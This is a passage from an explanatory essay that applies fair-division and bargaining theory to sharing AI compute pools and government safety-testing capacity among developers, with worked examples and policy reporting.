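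In a separate forecast, the consultancy Technopolis estimates that UK demand for AI compute is 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year now and will reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national programs meet about 15% of current demand. That share would be at least 5 billion hours, roughly 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year, so we can't use the forecast to judge how crowded AIRR will be.

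The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers, educators and students with machines owned by many providers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and counts more than 25 private-sector partners. According to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. NSF is now spending $35 million over five years on an operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, that will run a single portal, coordinate the providers and support users. Bruch does not list choosing among proposals as one of the center's tasks.

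Peer reviewers make that choice in the NAIRR Pilot. Researchers can submit a proposal of under three pages at any time, and the pilot reviews proposals about once a month. It has added a faster, two-week route for small, capped requests. If a good project needs more than its chosen machine can supply, staff move it to other machines that have room, according to the pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. NSF considers the pilot proof of demand for a national resource but gives no figure for how far requests exceed capacity.

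At Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models, about 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs, and at any moment they have asked for two to three times as many as the institute has. The institute's leaders decide in advance what proportion of GPU time each research effort should get. Managers then divide their share among the projects and people they are responsible for, and the scheduler uses these budgets to choose among waiting jobs.

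At Runway, which trains video-generation models, teams have reserved quotas. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes a shared queue that lets other jobs borrow idle machines and interrupts those jobs when the owners need the machines back.

### When the operator adds machines

An AIRR award is a fixed number of hours, so it stays the same size when the pool grows. In June 2026, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gave the maximum Gateway award as 10,000 hours. In October, UKRI changed the Cambridge machine on this route from Dawn to Zenith and kept the same maximum. The government plans to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. If awards stayed the same size, a twentyfold expansion would cut each project's share of the pool to a twentieth of what it was, and the extra hours would go to additional projects. Gateway users can ask for a one-time 50% increase, but only after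 using more than 90% of their original hours.

AIRR therefore satisfies resource monotonicity while existing awards last, but it may not in the next round of applications. Suppose one group of proposals has a budget of 1.2 million hours. Reviewers rank a request for 1.4 million hours first, followed by two requests for 600,000 each. If officials pass over the request that doesn't fit, both smaller projects get all the hours they asked for. If the budget then rises to 1.5 million hours, the first request fits and the smaller projects get nothing. Officials could avoid this by offering the first project a smaller award, but a large training run might be useless if cut short. The call's published rules do not cover this case.

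In the US, new capacity also goes to new proposals. Georgia Tech (2026) will make at least 90% of its new Nexus supercomputer available to researchers nationwide through peer review coordinated by ACCESS, an NSF-funded program. Under the ACCESS rules, existing projects must request a supplement to get extra time, whereas in the theory a bargaining rule would recalculate everyone's share.

Percentage budgets, by contrast, grow in proportion to the pool if the percentages stay fixed. If a project at Ai2 had 10% of the time on 1,000 GPUs, it would have the equivalent of 100 GPUs, and this would rise to 150 if the pool grew to 1,500. But Ai2's leaders set the percentages according to likely impact, and they could assign all 500 new GPUs to one project. No project would lose GPU time, but the share of any other project with 100 GPUs would fall from 10% to under 7%. How to divide new GPUs is a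 practical question for Ai2 because its capacity grew in May 2026, when new NVIDIA systems began to come online under a $152 million award described in Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

### When a newcomer arrives

AIRR protects its current users from any shortage a newcomer causes, although population monotonicity is meant to make earlier members share it. UKRI limits new Gateway awards according to how many projects are already running, so a newcomer takes nothing from those projects and may get no compute. No earlier user gains from the newcomer's arrival, so the axiom holds, but the newcomer bears the whole shortage. This protection lasts only until the award ends. A former user who wants more time then has to apply again and ranks behind equally good applicants who have never used the system.

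Experienced applicants have an advantage on the larger routes. Reviewers for the *AI open access call* consider an applicant's previous use of GPUs. An earlier route for medium-sized projects, which UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes, held back most of a newcomer's award during a one-month trial. Officials wanted to see whether the project could use so many GPUs, for example by consuming at least 10,000 GPU hours. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant two projects with the same needs could start on different terms.

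At Ai2, the effect of a new project depends on which manager it joins. Suppose one manager has 60% of the GPU time and divides it equally between two projects, while another manager has 40% for a single project. If the first manager adds a third project, the original two drop from 30% each to 20% each, while the other manager's project keeps its 40%. No existing project gains, so population monotonicity holds, but only the projects under the newcomer's manager lose time. The institute's leaders could spread the loss by moving some of the second manager's time to the first.

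A new team at Runway could get a quota from machines that nobody has reserved. The existing teams would keep their quotas but have fewer idle machines to borrow, so the heaviest borrowers would lose the most.

### Guaranteed minimums and unused time

Most AIRR and NAIRR applicants have no guaranteed minimum amount of compute, since an unsuccessful proposal gets nothing. An equal split would be impractical because so many people could apply. Even successful AIRR applicants have no firm guarantee, because the government reserves the right to pause their access for high-priority projects and urgent national needs.

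One part of AIRR comes closer to the fair share guarantee. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets aside up to 6 million GPU-hours over three years for a group of research fellows. The starting point is 500,000 hours per fellow, which implies 12 fellows. If some need less, UKRI can give the rest to others.

Suppose four fellows can each use 200,000 hours and the other eight can each use 800,000. The starting shares leave 1.2 million hours unused. If UKRI divides these equally among the other eight, each gets 650,000 in total.

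| Rule | Each of the four smaller users | Each of the eight larger users |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, with unused hours passed on equally | 200,000 | 650,000 |
| Nash solution | 200,000 | 650,000 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 167,000 | 667,000 |

The Nash solution gives the same result if each fellow's payoff is the number of hours they can use. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every fellow five-sixths of the hours they could use, so it takes hours from people who asked for less than half of an equal share. Many fellows would probably find the Nash result fairer, but UKRI hasn't committed to it. UKRI will manage awards "across the cohort" and may reassign time that stays unused for long periods to the research with the greatest impact.

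Runway guarantees each team a minimum quota and lets teams borrow beyond it so that the machines are fully used. If we treat each team's quota as its disagreement point, a team that borrows gains without pushing any other team below its quota. Kafonek and Dorsey report that this arrangement raised GPU utilization by more than 20 percentage points.

Ai2 had previously given important projects exclusive use of some GPUs, but these sat idle when a team had no experiments ready. Time budgets let a team use less in one week and more in another. NVIDIA describes a common way to do this, in which the scheduler tracks past use. When teams compete for capacity beyond their quotas, the scheduler lowers the priority of those that have recently used a lot and raises the priority of those that have been waiting. The division evens out over days or weeks, which may be too late for a developer with a deadline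 the next day.

### Merit as a rival principle

Administrators of these pools mostly want to get the most value from scarce machines. UKRI asks whether a Gateway project will benefit wider research and support government priorities such as economic growth and health. Ai2 reasons that nobody can forecast how much compute a novel experiment will need, but an institute can decide in advance which research matters most. Under its earlier system, researchers set the priority of their own jobs, and eventually every job that ran had high priority. The new budgets let leaders "think like investors" before anyone submits a job.

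Reviewers in the UK score proposals from different fields on a common scale of one to five stars. Merit review uses this scale to find the most promising projects, even if the others get nothing, whereas the egalitarian solution needs a common unit to equalize gains. If A's proposal improves and nobody else's changes, A's score should not fall. Merit review therefore protects the developer whose options improve, much as individual monotonicity does, but it doesn't protect B, which A may now outrank.

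In bargaining, A's older cluster raised its share of the pool, but an outside option can also hurt an applicant. AIRR reviewers look for opportunities that "would not be possible without access to the AIRR" and for research that depends on scaling up. Suppose A could complete half of its project on the older cluster, and reviewers rejected its application for that reason. A would then complete only that half. Without the older cluster, it might have won an award and completed the whole project. Favoring applicants who lack alternatives makes sense for a funder that wants to support research that would not otherwise happen, but it gives applicants a reason to understate the compute they already own.

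Public pools also have legal reasons to treat similar projects differently. Under the UK's subsidy rules, UKRI lets compute make up to 45% of a small company's eligible costs for experimental development, but only 25% of a large company's. Symmetry would require equal treatment if the two companies were in identical positions, but the rules count size as a relevant difference, which the graph of payoffs would not show.

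The weakness of merit review is that somebody has to predict which research will succeed. Drawing lots among proposals with similar scores at least avoids treating small differences as meaningful. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* defends having applicants review each other's proposals as a faster and potentially more democratic method that saves officials from recruiting outside reviewers. Officials assign the proposals so that reviewers can't improve their own ranking by marking down someone else.

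### Academics, colleagues and commercial rivals

An AIRR applicant can't block an agreement as a party to a bargaining problem can, because refusing an award frees the hours for someone else. Teams at Ai2 and Runway work for the organization that controls the machines, so they can't leave with their part of the cluster. In all four pools, the theory is therefore more useful for advising an administrator than for predicting what the users would agree on. The theory would fit much better if several companies had contributed their own machines and could withdraw them.

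Universities are AIRR's heaviest users, and NAIRR mainly serves researchers and educators, while companies act as suppliers. Applicants are most likely to be direct competitors on the AIRR route for small and medium-sized businesses, where UKRI offers 20,000 GPU-hours for developing AI products before they go on sale. Two start-ups with similar products could easily apply at the same time.

Rivalry makes peer review harder, because a company may not want a competitor to read its training plans, even under confidentiality rules. It also means that one company's allocation can harm another. An academic whose proposal fails can still learn from the results that successful applicants publish. But if a larger pool gives two rival companies 50% more machines each, and the first uses its extra machines to take customers from the second, the second may be worse off than before the expansion. Measuring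 resource monotonicity in GPU-hours would miss that loss.

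## Can safety-testing capacity be divided by the same rules?

AI developers may compete for the people who test their models before release. A shortage of testing is harder to measure than a shortage of GPUs because each test needs several scarce things at once. Some testers must know enough about hacking or biology to judge how people could misuse the model. Classified tests require secure facilities and staff with security clearances. The testers also need computing power to run the model, and they have to finish before its planned release.

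A testing team can do less work before a shorter deadline. The US government proposed a 90-day window for reviewing a model before release but cut it to 30 days in the final version, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. One tester can do nearly 13 weeks of work in 90 days, but finishing that work in 30 days takes three testers. The shorter window would matter little if models arrived one at a time throughout the year, but when several developers want to launch in the same month, the team has less time over which to spread its work.

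### How much capacity do the testers have?

In the US, a small division of the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) assesses new models. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute at roughly $80 million.

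At least five developers share the American center, CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Even if CAISI spent its whole budget testing these five companies' models, it would have only $2 million a year for each.

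Budgets are a rough guide to testing capacity, because a team also needs experienced people who stay. The government hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the center still had no permanent leader in November. The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If they stop working on tests, the loss will be noticeable at such a small center, although ABC News notes that some people expect closer ties to the president to bring it more attention and perhaps more money. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its test reports, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much it can do.

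OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support. A developer can have good reason to want this even though its rivals would benefit too, because a larger team could shorten everyone's wait.

Independent evaluators could add testing capacity. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they also work for the Defense Department, and unless the government pays for more staff, they would have to take some of the testing time from that work.

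### A framework with unpublished terms

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order that created the 30-day window. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework with AI developers and required them to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

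The order does not cover what happens if five developers want the same 30 days. The framework may cover this, but the public cannot check. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House met its August 1 deadline but refused to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework. CBS News (2026) found that the White House still hadn't published it as of September 10.

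The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the text in August and sued for it on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of them was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government withheld the records despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

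Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. Publishing a rule for dividing the testers' time would reveal much less. Without a published rule, developers can't predict how much testing they will get, and nobody can check whether the government treats two developers with the same needs alike.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It also wants the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Addressing both concerns would improve fairness as well as accuracy, because early access to a powerful model is itself a scarce good.

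### Should US testers go first?

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

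The senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners. Anthropic appeared to have complied, since it had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to the British testers.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the UK institute early access. The Straits Times carried a Reuters account of that report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the developers nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions about it.

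Asking the two governments to take turns can waste testing capacity even if both have plenty of testers. Suppose a developer plans to launch in four weeks. If both teams start immediately, each has four weeks to test. If the American team goes first and takes three weeks, the British team has only one, even though its budget is about eight times as large. The developer could delay its launch to give the British team more time, but then it loses time because the governments took turns.

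The US government could reply that a model able to break into computer systems threatens its own citizens, and that it should fix any weaknesses the tests reveal before anyone else gets access. This is a reasonable argument for going first when the tests might reveal a serious weakness in US networks, but it is less convincing as a policy for every new model. British users face risks from these models too, and a second team may notice something the first missed.

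### Dividing 12 tester-weeks

To apply the bargaining rules to safety testing, suppose one team of three testers has four weeks before developers A and B both plan to launch, or 12 tester-weeks in total. A's test plan needs 6 tester-weeks and B's needs 12. Each developer's payoff is the share of its plan that the team completes, and both get 0 if the developers can't agree on a division.

The team could complete either plan if it did nothing else, so the ideal point is (1, 1). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution therefore completes the same share x of both plans:

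6x + 12x = 12.

This makes x two-thirds, so A gets 4 weeks and B gets 8.

Under the Nash solution, if A gets a weeks and B gets b weeks, the product of their payoffs is

(a / 6) × (b / 12) = ab / 72.

With 12 weeks in total, the product is largest when each developer gets 6. The testers then complete all of A's plan and half of B's.

Now suppose A automates some of its tests and needs only 3 tester-weeks. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution covers 12/15, or 80%, of each plan. The Nash solution gives A all 3 weeks and B the other 9.

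| Situation | Rule | Weeks for A | Weeks for B | Share of A's plan | Share of B's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needs 6 weeks | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4 | 8 | 67% | 67% |
| A needs 6 weeks | Nash | 6 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| A needs 3 weeks | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.4 | 9.6 | 80% | 80% |
| A needs 3 weeks | Nash | 3 | 9 | 100% | 75% |

Nobody loses from the automation under either rule, so neither rule violates individual monotonicity here. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A gives up 1.6 weeks of testers' time but still has more of its plan completed. Under the Nash solution, the testers were already completing A's whole plan, so B gets the entire benefit, and A would have no reason to pay for the automation unless it expected to launch sooner.

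This is part of the strongest argument for equal fractions. Everybody gains when anybody makes testing more efficient, and no developer releases a model much less thoroughly tested than its rival's. Customers comparing two products may also care more about how complete the tests were than how long they took. The argument still assumes that neither developer has padded its plan.

As with the research fellows' GPU-hours, the Nash solution gives the same result here as equal time with any unused time passed on. Equal time is appealing because it protects a developer's share from its rival's choices. Suppose B's plan originally needed 6 weeks, so the team could complete both plans. B then builds a more complicated model, which extends its plan to 12 weeks. Equal fractions would take 2 weeks away from A, whose own model hasn't changed. With equal time, A still gets its 6 weeks, and B has to deal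 with the extra work it created. An operator can also check equal time with a calendar, without judging anyone's test plan.

Both rules treat one tester-week as interchangeable with another, which may not be true. Suppose hacking experts supply 6 of the 12 weeks and biologists supply the other 6. A's plan needs 6 weeks from the hacking experts, while B's needs 6 weeks from each group, used in equal amounts. Under either rule, each plan gets 3 of the hacking experts' weeks, so the team can complete only half of each plan, and 3 of the biologists' weeks go unused. If the weeks were interchangeable, the team could complete two-thirds of both plans. Hacking experts are in short supply, so the operator should hire another one before adding any more biologists.

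### When half a test is worthless

Half a test plan can still be useful if the testers start with the most important questions. If each developer's payoff is the square root of the share completed, for example, neither rule's division changes. But some plans are useful only when complete. A regulator or customer might accept only a full report, and half a plan would then be as useless as half the GPUs for a training job that can't run on them.

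With 12 weeks, the team can then complete A's plan or B's, but not both, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash solutions both give a coin toss. Cutting A's plan to 3 weeks through automation no longer helps, because the two plans together still need 15 weeks. With the original plans, hiring more testers also makes no difference until the team has 18 weeks, which is enough for both plans.

If the developers can postpone their launches, they could use a queue instead. The three testers need six calendar weeks to complete both plans, but the order affects how long each developer waits.

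| Method | A's tests finish | B's tests finish |
|---|---|---|
| A goes first | Week 2 | Week 6 |
| B goes first | Week 6 | Week 4 |
| Equal time | Week 4 | Week 6 |
| Equal fractions | Week 6 | Week 6 |

Equal fractions is the worst method here because the developers can't use partial results, though it looked fair when they could. It assigns one tester to A and two to B to keep both plans equally complete, so neither developer has a usable result until the end. If A goes first instead, A finishes four weeks earlier and B finishes at the same time as before.

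Serving the shortest plan first gives the lowest average wait, but B could wait indefinitely if developers with shorter plans kept arriving. First come, first served prevents this. It also handles most of the changes that cause problems for the other rules. If A is first in the queue and the operator hires a fourth tester, A finishes after 1.5 weeks and B after 4.5. If A instead automates half its plan, both finish a week earlier. A newcomer joins at the end, so it doesn't delay anyone already waiting. The operator doesn't need to compare the developers' payoffs or decide whose model matters more.

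A queue may give two developers with identical needs very different results because one applied a day earlier. This is easier to accept if they submit many models over several years, since each will sometimes be ahead, than if one early launch could win most of the customers. A queue also encourages developers to submit unfinished models, so testers may spend time on versions that nobody will release. B still has to wait longer if A's plan grows while A is ahead in the queue.

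### Developers that can release without testing

So far, both disagreement payoffs have been 0, which is reasonable if neither developer can release an untested model. A developer that can release one has a higher disagreement payoff.

Suppose A can launch now, without tests, for a payoff of 0.8. If it waits for the testers, a rival takes some of its customers, but a better-tested model is worth more. Its payoff from waiting is

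0.6 + 0.4x,

where x is the share of its plan that the testers complete. A therefore gains from waiting only if they complete more than half. B can't launch without testing, so its payoff is still the share of its plan completed.

B can now get at most 9 weeks, because A would refuse anything less than 3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 5.25 weeks and B 6.75, compared with 4 and 8 before. The testers complete about 88% of A's plan but only 56% of B's. The Nash solution still gives each developer 6 weeks, since A can't use more than that.

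As with A's older cluster, this makes sense as a prediction but is hard to defend as a recommendation. A gets extra help from the testers because it is willing to release a model without them, and B gets less because it has to follow stricter rules. The operator could ignore A's threat and keep the original 4 weeks. Waiting would then give A a payoff of about 0.87, still more than launching now.

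In the US, it isn't clear what happens to a developer that refuses testing. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, so a refusal carries no formal penalty. But Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models that month because of a Commerce Department directive, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for future releases. After these events, a developer may agree to voluntary tests because it expects something worse if it refuses.

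The government's review will cover only closed models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, from giga.law, attributes the same description of the plan to three people familiar with a White House meeting. The open models that Meta and Nvidia are developing would therefore not be reviewed. This saves the testers some work, but it doesn't obviously protect the public. If someone discovers a problem after release, a company can restrict access to a closed model but can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

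### Should the riskiest model go first?

Bargaining theory is about dividing things fairly among the people who are bargaining. If A and B would both rather launch today than wait for tests, efficiency requires letting them launch. But many of the people a dangerous model could harm are neither its developers nor its customers, and they have no say in the agreement.

Suppose a complete test of A's model would prevent $10 million of expected harm, and a complete test of B's would prevent $60 million. Half a test prevents half as much, and each developer fixes whatever the testers find. For now, suppose both developers will launch after four weeks whether or not the tests are complete.

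| Principle | Weeks for A | Weeks for B | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fractions | 4 | 8 | $47 million |
| Equal time | 6 | 6 | $40 million |
| First come, first served, with A first | 6 | 6 | $40 million |
| Highest risk first | 0 | 12 | $60 million |

A week spent testing B's model prevents three times as much harm as a week spent on A's, so priority by risk gives B all 12 weeks. A can legitimately complain that the testers ignored it, but A loses a service, while the alternative would let other people suffer $13–20 million of additional harm so that the developers feel fairly treated. If the estimates are even roughly right, this is a strong reason to put risk ahead of fairness between companies.

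Adding a representative of the public as a third party, whose payoff is the amount of harm prevented, does less than we might expect. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky division of 4 and 8 weeks, the public already gets 78% of its best possible result, more than the 67% that A and B get, so the rule leaves the division unchanged. The Nash solution moves some time to B, making the division about 4.7 and 7.3 weeks, but it still prevents only $44 million of harm. Both rules give the public the same standing as one company, even though it may include millions of people.

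The case for risk priority depends on what happens to untested models. If neither developer can launch without a complete test, an untested model stays in the laboratory and doesn't harm customers. The queue then determines who waits, and first come, first served looks much better. Waiting can still hurt the public, since the June order is partly meant to give hospitals, banks and utilities access to AI that could help them defend their computers. If A can launch untested but B can't, the testers should probably start with A, although B's model is more dangerous. They should first test the model where testing prevents the most harm, which isn't always the riskiest one.

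They also have to estimate the risk before testing. The classified benchmark in the US framework offers a partial solution, because a short test can show which models need a longer one. Suppose half a week per model is enough to discover that B's is riskier. The testers can spend the other 11 weeks on B's plan and prevent $55 million of harm. If they guessed at random which model to test first, they would prevent $50 million on average.

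But a benchmark can rank models only by the risks it measures. The US tests assess hacking abilities, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon might therefore get low priority.

Under risk priority, a developer can also lose testing time by making its model safer. Suppose B adds safeguards, and a complete test would now prevent $18 million of harm instead of $60 million. Each week spent on B's model then prevents $1.5 million of harm, slightly less than the $1.7 million for A's. A moves to the front of the queue and gets 6 weeks, so the testers complete only half of B's plan. If B needs a complete test before it can launch, the safeguards have delayed its release. The operator can avoid this if a safer model also needs fewer tests. If the safeguards reduce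 B's plan from 12 weeks to 6, the testers have time to complete both plans.

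## Can a developer gain by misreporting needs or holding back capacity?

A developer can pad its test plan to get more of the testers' time. In the 12-week example, if A honestly reports that it needs 6 weeks, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 4 weeks and B 8, enough for two-thirds of each plan. If A claims to need 12 weeks, as B does, each developer gets 6. As long as A puts its real tests first, the testers then complete all of them but only half of B's plan.

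A can sometimes get all the time it needs with a smaller lie. If A claims r weeks and B honestly claims 12, A gets 12r / (r + 12) weeks. If A's plan really takes 3 weeks, A could get all 3 by claiming 4. Claiming more than 12 adds nothing, because the rule compares what A gets with the most the team could give it, which is 12 weeks.

Individual monotonicity does not protect against this lie. If we measure A's payoff in useful weeks instead of the share of its plan, a longer plan appears to improve A's options, because A can apparently use 12 weeks instead of 6. The axiom forbids giving A less after an improvement, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it more. The operator cannot tell from the graph whether the improvement is real.

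Under the Nash solution, A gains nothing from the lie. The rule divides the time equally until somebody has enough, so A gets 6 weeks whether it reports 6 or 12. Ghodsi and colleagues consider this capped equal split the only reasonable way to divide a single resource if users should get their fair share and have no reason to lie. But the operator has to know who counts as one developer. If B could register a subsidiary as a separate developer, the two would together get 8 of the 12 weeks.

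### DRF with a limited amount of work

DRF differs from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when needs are finite, because it measures shares against the whole pool rather than against what each developer can use. The operator can check the size of the pool without relying on anyone's report. With 12 tester-weeks, DRF gives each developer 6, and A can't change this by overstating the needs in its plan.

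In *Multi-resource Fair Allocation with Bounded Number of Tasks in Cloud Computing Systems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2014) study the same issue on a cluster with 18 CPUs and 36 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of B's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. With unlimited work, DRF would run 6 of A's tasks and 4 of B's. If A has only 5 tasks and B only 3, both finish everything, with unequal dominant shares of 5/9 and 1/2.

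Now suppose A has 3 tasks and B has more than the cluster can run. DRF runs all 3 of A's tasks and 5 of B's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution runs about 2.6 of A's and 5.1 of B's, but A could get all 3 run by claiming to have 3.6.

Li and colleagues proved that under DRF, no developer can gain by lying about how many tasks it has or what each task needs. Even a group of developers can't coordinate a lie that benefits all its members.

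- Each liar must have had unfinished tasks under honest reporting. DRF gives developers with unfinished tasks the highest dominant share, so nobody's share was higher than the liars'.
- To run more tasks, the liars need more of every resource, including one that had already run out. Some honest developer must therefore have lost part of that resource.
- This developer now has unfinished tasks and a lower dominant share than the liars. DRF would have served it first, so the lie can't have worked.

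Developers may care more about when their work finishes than about how much they get at any moment. *Fair and Efficient Allocations with Limited Demands* (Narayana and Kash, 2021) studies a version of DRF that recalculates the division whenever a job finishes. This version still gives developers no reason to lie about the resources their jobs require, but it can delay a job without helping anyone.

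In one example, the first job needs all of the memory and half of the network for one hour, and the second needs a quarter of the memory and all of the network for one hour. Under DRF, both finish after 1.5 hours. A rule that minimizes the product of the completion times, much as the Nash solution maximizes the product of payoffs, finishes the first job after 1.17 hours without delaying the second. This rule is not strategyproof, but an operator who trusts the reports could reasonably prefer it.

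### How much can a lie gain under the Nash solution?

With several resources, a developer can gain by lying under the Nash solution, as B did by exaggerating its memory needs on the 9-CPU cluster. *Manipulability of the Price Mechanism for Data Centers*, by Bodwin, Friedman and Shenker, shows that in the equivalent market with equal budgets, a lie can multiply the liar's payoff by at most 2 − 1/n, where n is the number of developers.

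Their example with three developers reaches this limit. Suppose A needs only GPUs, while B and C each need 1.5% of the memory for every 1% of the GPUs. If everyone is honest, each gets a third of the GPUs. Now suppose A claims to need 0.6% of the memory for every 1% of the GPUs. Memory becomes the scarce resource and GPUs become free, so each developer spends its budget on a third of the memory. That share entitles A to five-ninths of the GPUs and leaves B and C with two-ninths each. A doesn't use its memory, and it runs 67% more tasks than it would have by being honest.

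Such large gains require an unusual combination of needs. When Bodwin and colleagues drew the needs at random, the gains were typically below 7% with two developers, 1% with six and 0.5% with ten. If every developer needs a larger fraction of the GPUs than of any other resource, none can gain by lying. This may be true of many AI clusters, in which case misreporting is little reason for the operator to avoid a market. If k of the n developers collude, at least one of them gains by a factor of at most 2 − k/n, although the group's total gain may be larger than a single liar's.

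An operator can't get around the problem by setting prices that reproduce DRF, because such prices don't always exist. Suppose some developers need only GPUs and others need only memory, so both resources must have a price. Two other developers mainly need GPUs, but one needs twice as much memory as the other. DRF gives these two the same share of the GPUs, so the bundle with more memory costs more at any prices, even though the two developers have the same budget.

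### Lies about machines that can replace each other

When utilities are additive, no efficient rule that treats identical developers alike can be strategyproof. Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore examine which lies benefit a developer. Under the rescaled leximin solution, a developer gains by understating the value of what it receives and exaggerating the value of what it doesn't, as long as the lie is too small to change who shares which item.

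In the earlier example, A lost part of its favorite batch of chips when a new batch was added, because B's and C's fractions of their best possible payoffs had fallen. If A reports that its favorite batch is worth 2.5 to it instead of 3, its own fraction appears to be 2.5/4.5, or about 56%, the same as theirs, and A keeps the whole batch. Reporting that the two batches it doesn't receive are worth 1.2 each instead of 1 has the same effect.

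This second lie doesn't change the division under the Nash solution, which gives each batch to the developer whose payoff it raises by the highest percentage. The second batch is worth 3 to B, which is 60% of B's payoff of 5. A's payoff is 3, so A could claim the batch was worth anything up to 1.8, or 60% of 3, without affecting the division.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues call this property independence of lost bids. If a developer changes its reported value for something it doesn't receive, and still doesn't receive it, the change has no effect. This is useful because an operator can watch how a developer uses the chips it has, but can hardly check how it would have used chips it never got. The Nash solution is the only efficient rule that always selects a single set of payoffs, has this property, and treats identical developers alike.

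A developer can still lie about what it does receive. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) gives an example that we can adapt to two developers and three batches of chips.

| Developer | Value of batch 1 | Value of batch 2 | Value of batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If both are honest, A gets the first batch and B gets the other two, for payoffs of 2 each. Suppose A claims that the first batch is almost worthless to it. B can't use that batch, so A still gets it. A also gets nearly all of the second batch, because the Nash solution counts the first as worth almost nothing to A. A's payoff rises to almost 3 and B's falls to about 1. With n developers, the gain in examples like this approaches the same factor of 2 − 1/n.

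A developer usually needs to know a lot about the others to gain by lying. In one of Bogomolnaia and colleagues' examples, a developer that values an item at α does best by reporting the square root of α, which is an exaggeration if α is below 1 and an understatement if it is above 1. Goel and Krishnaswamy point out that if each person finds every part of a resource either useless or as good as any other useful part, a known strategyproof procedure produces the leximin division. In that case, an operator could ask developers only which machines they can use.

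### Blocking growth and discarding resources

A developer that would lose from a larger pool has a reason to keep it small. Under DRF, A does best if the 9-CPU cluster grows to about 16 CPUs, and it loses if the operator adds 27 CPUs. It would therefore support buying the first seven and oppose the other 20, although B would benefit from all of them.

If the extra CPUs belong to A, it may even want to destroy some of them. If A has promised all 27 to the pool, it can run 3.5 tasks instead of 2.7 by scrapping 20 before they arrive. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai trace this throw-away paradox to Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg, who described in 1974 how someone can gain by discarding part of what they own. A familiar example is a farmer who burns crops to raise the market price.

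Only resource monotonicity removes A's reason to discard the CPUs. Individual monotonicity doesn't, because the CPUs mainly improve B's options. The Nash solution isn't resource monotonic in this cluster, and A would oppose the purchase even more strongly than under DRF, since it would lose almost half of its output.

Sabotage may be hard to recognize, because A could delay a delivery, raise security objections or argue that the money would be better spent elsewhere. Some of these objections may be sincere, so the operator would do better to change the rule than to guess at A's motives.

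Legislators have changed a division rule for this kind of reason before. Under a formula the US once used to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, Alabama could lose a seat if the House grew. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai note that such anomalies led to new formulas. The current one avoids the anomalies but gives up a basic guarantee of proportionality, and they take this as evidence that people care about monotonicity as much as about proportional shares.

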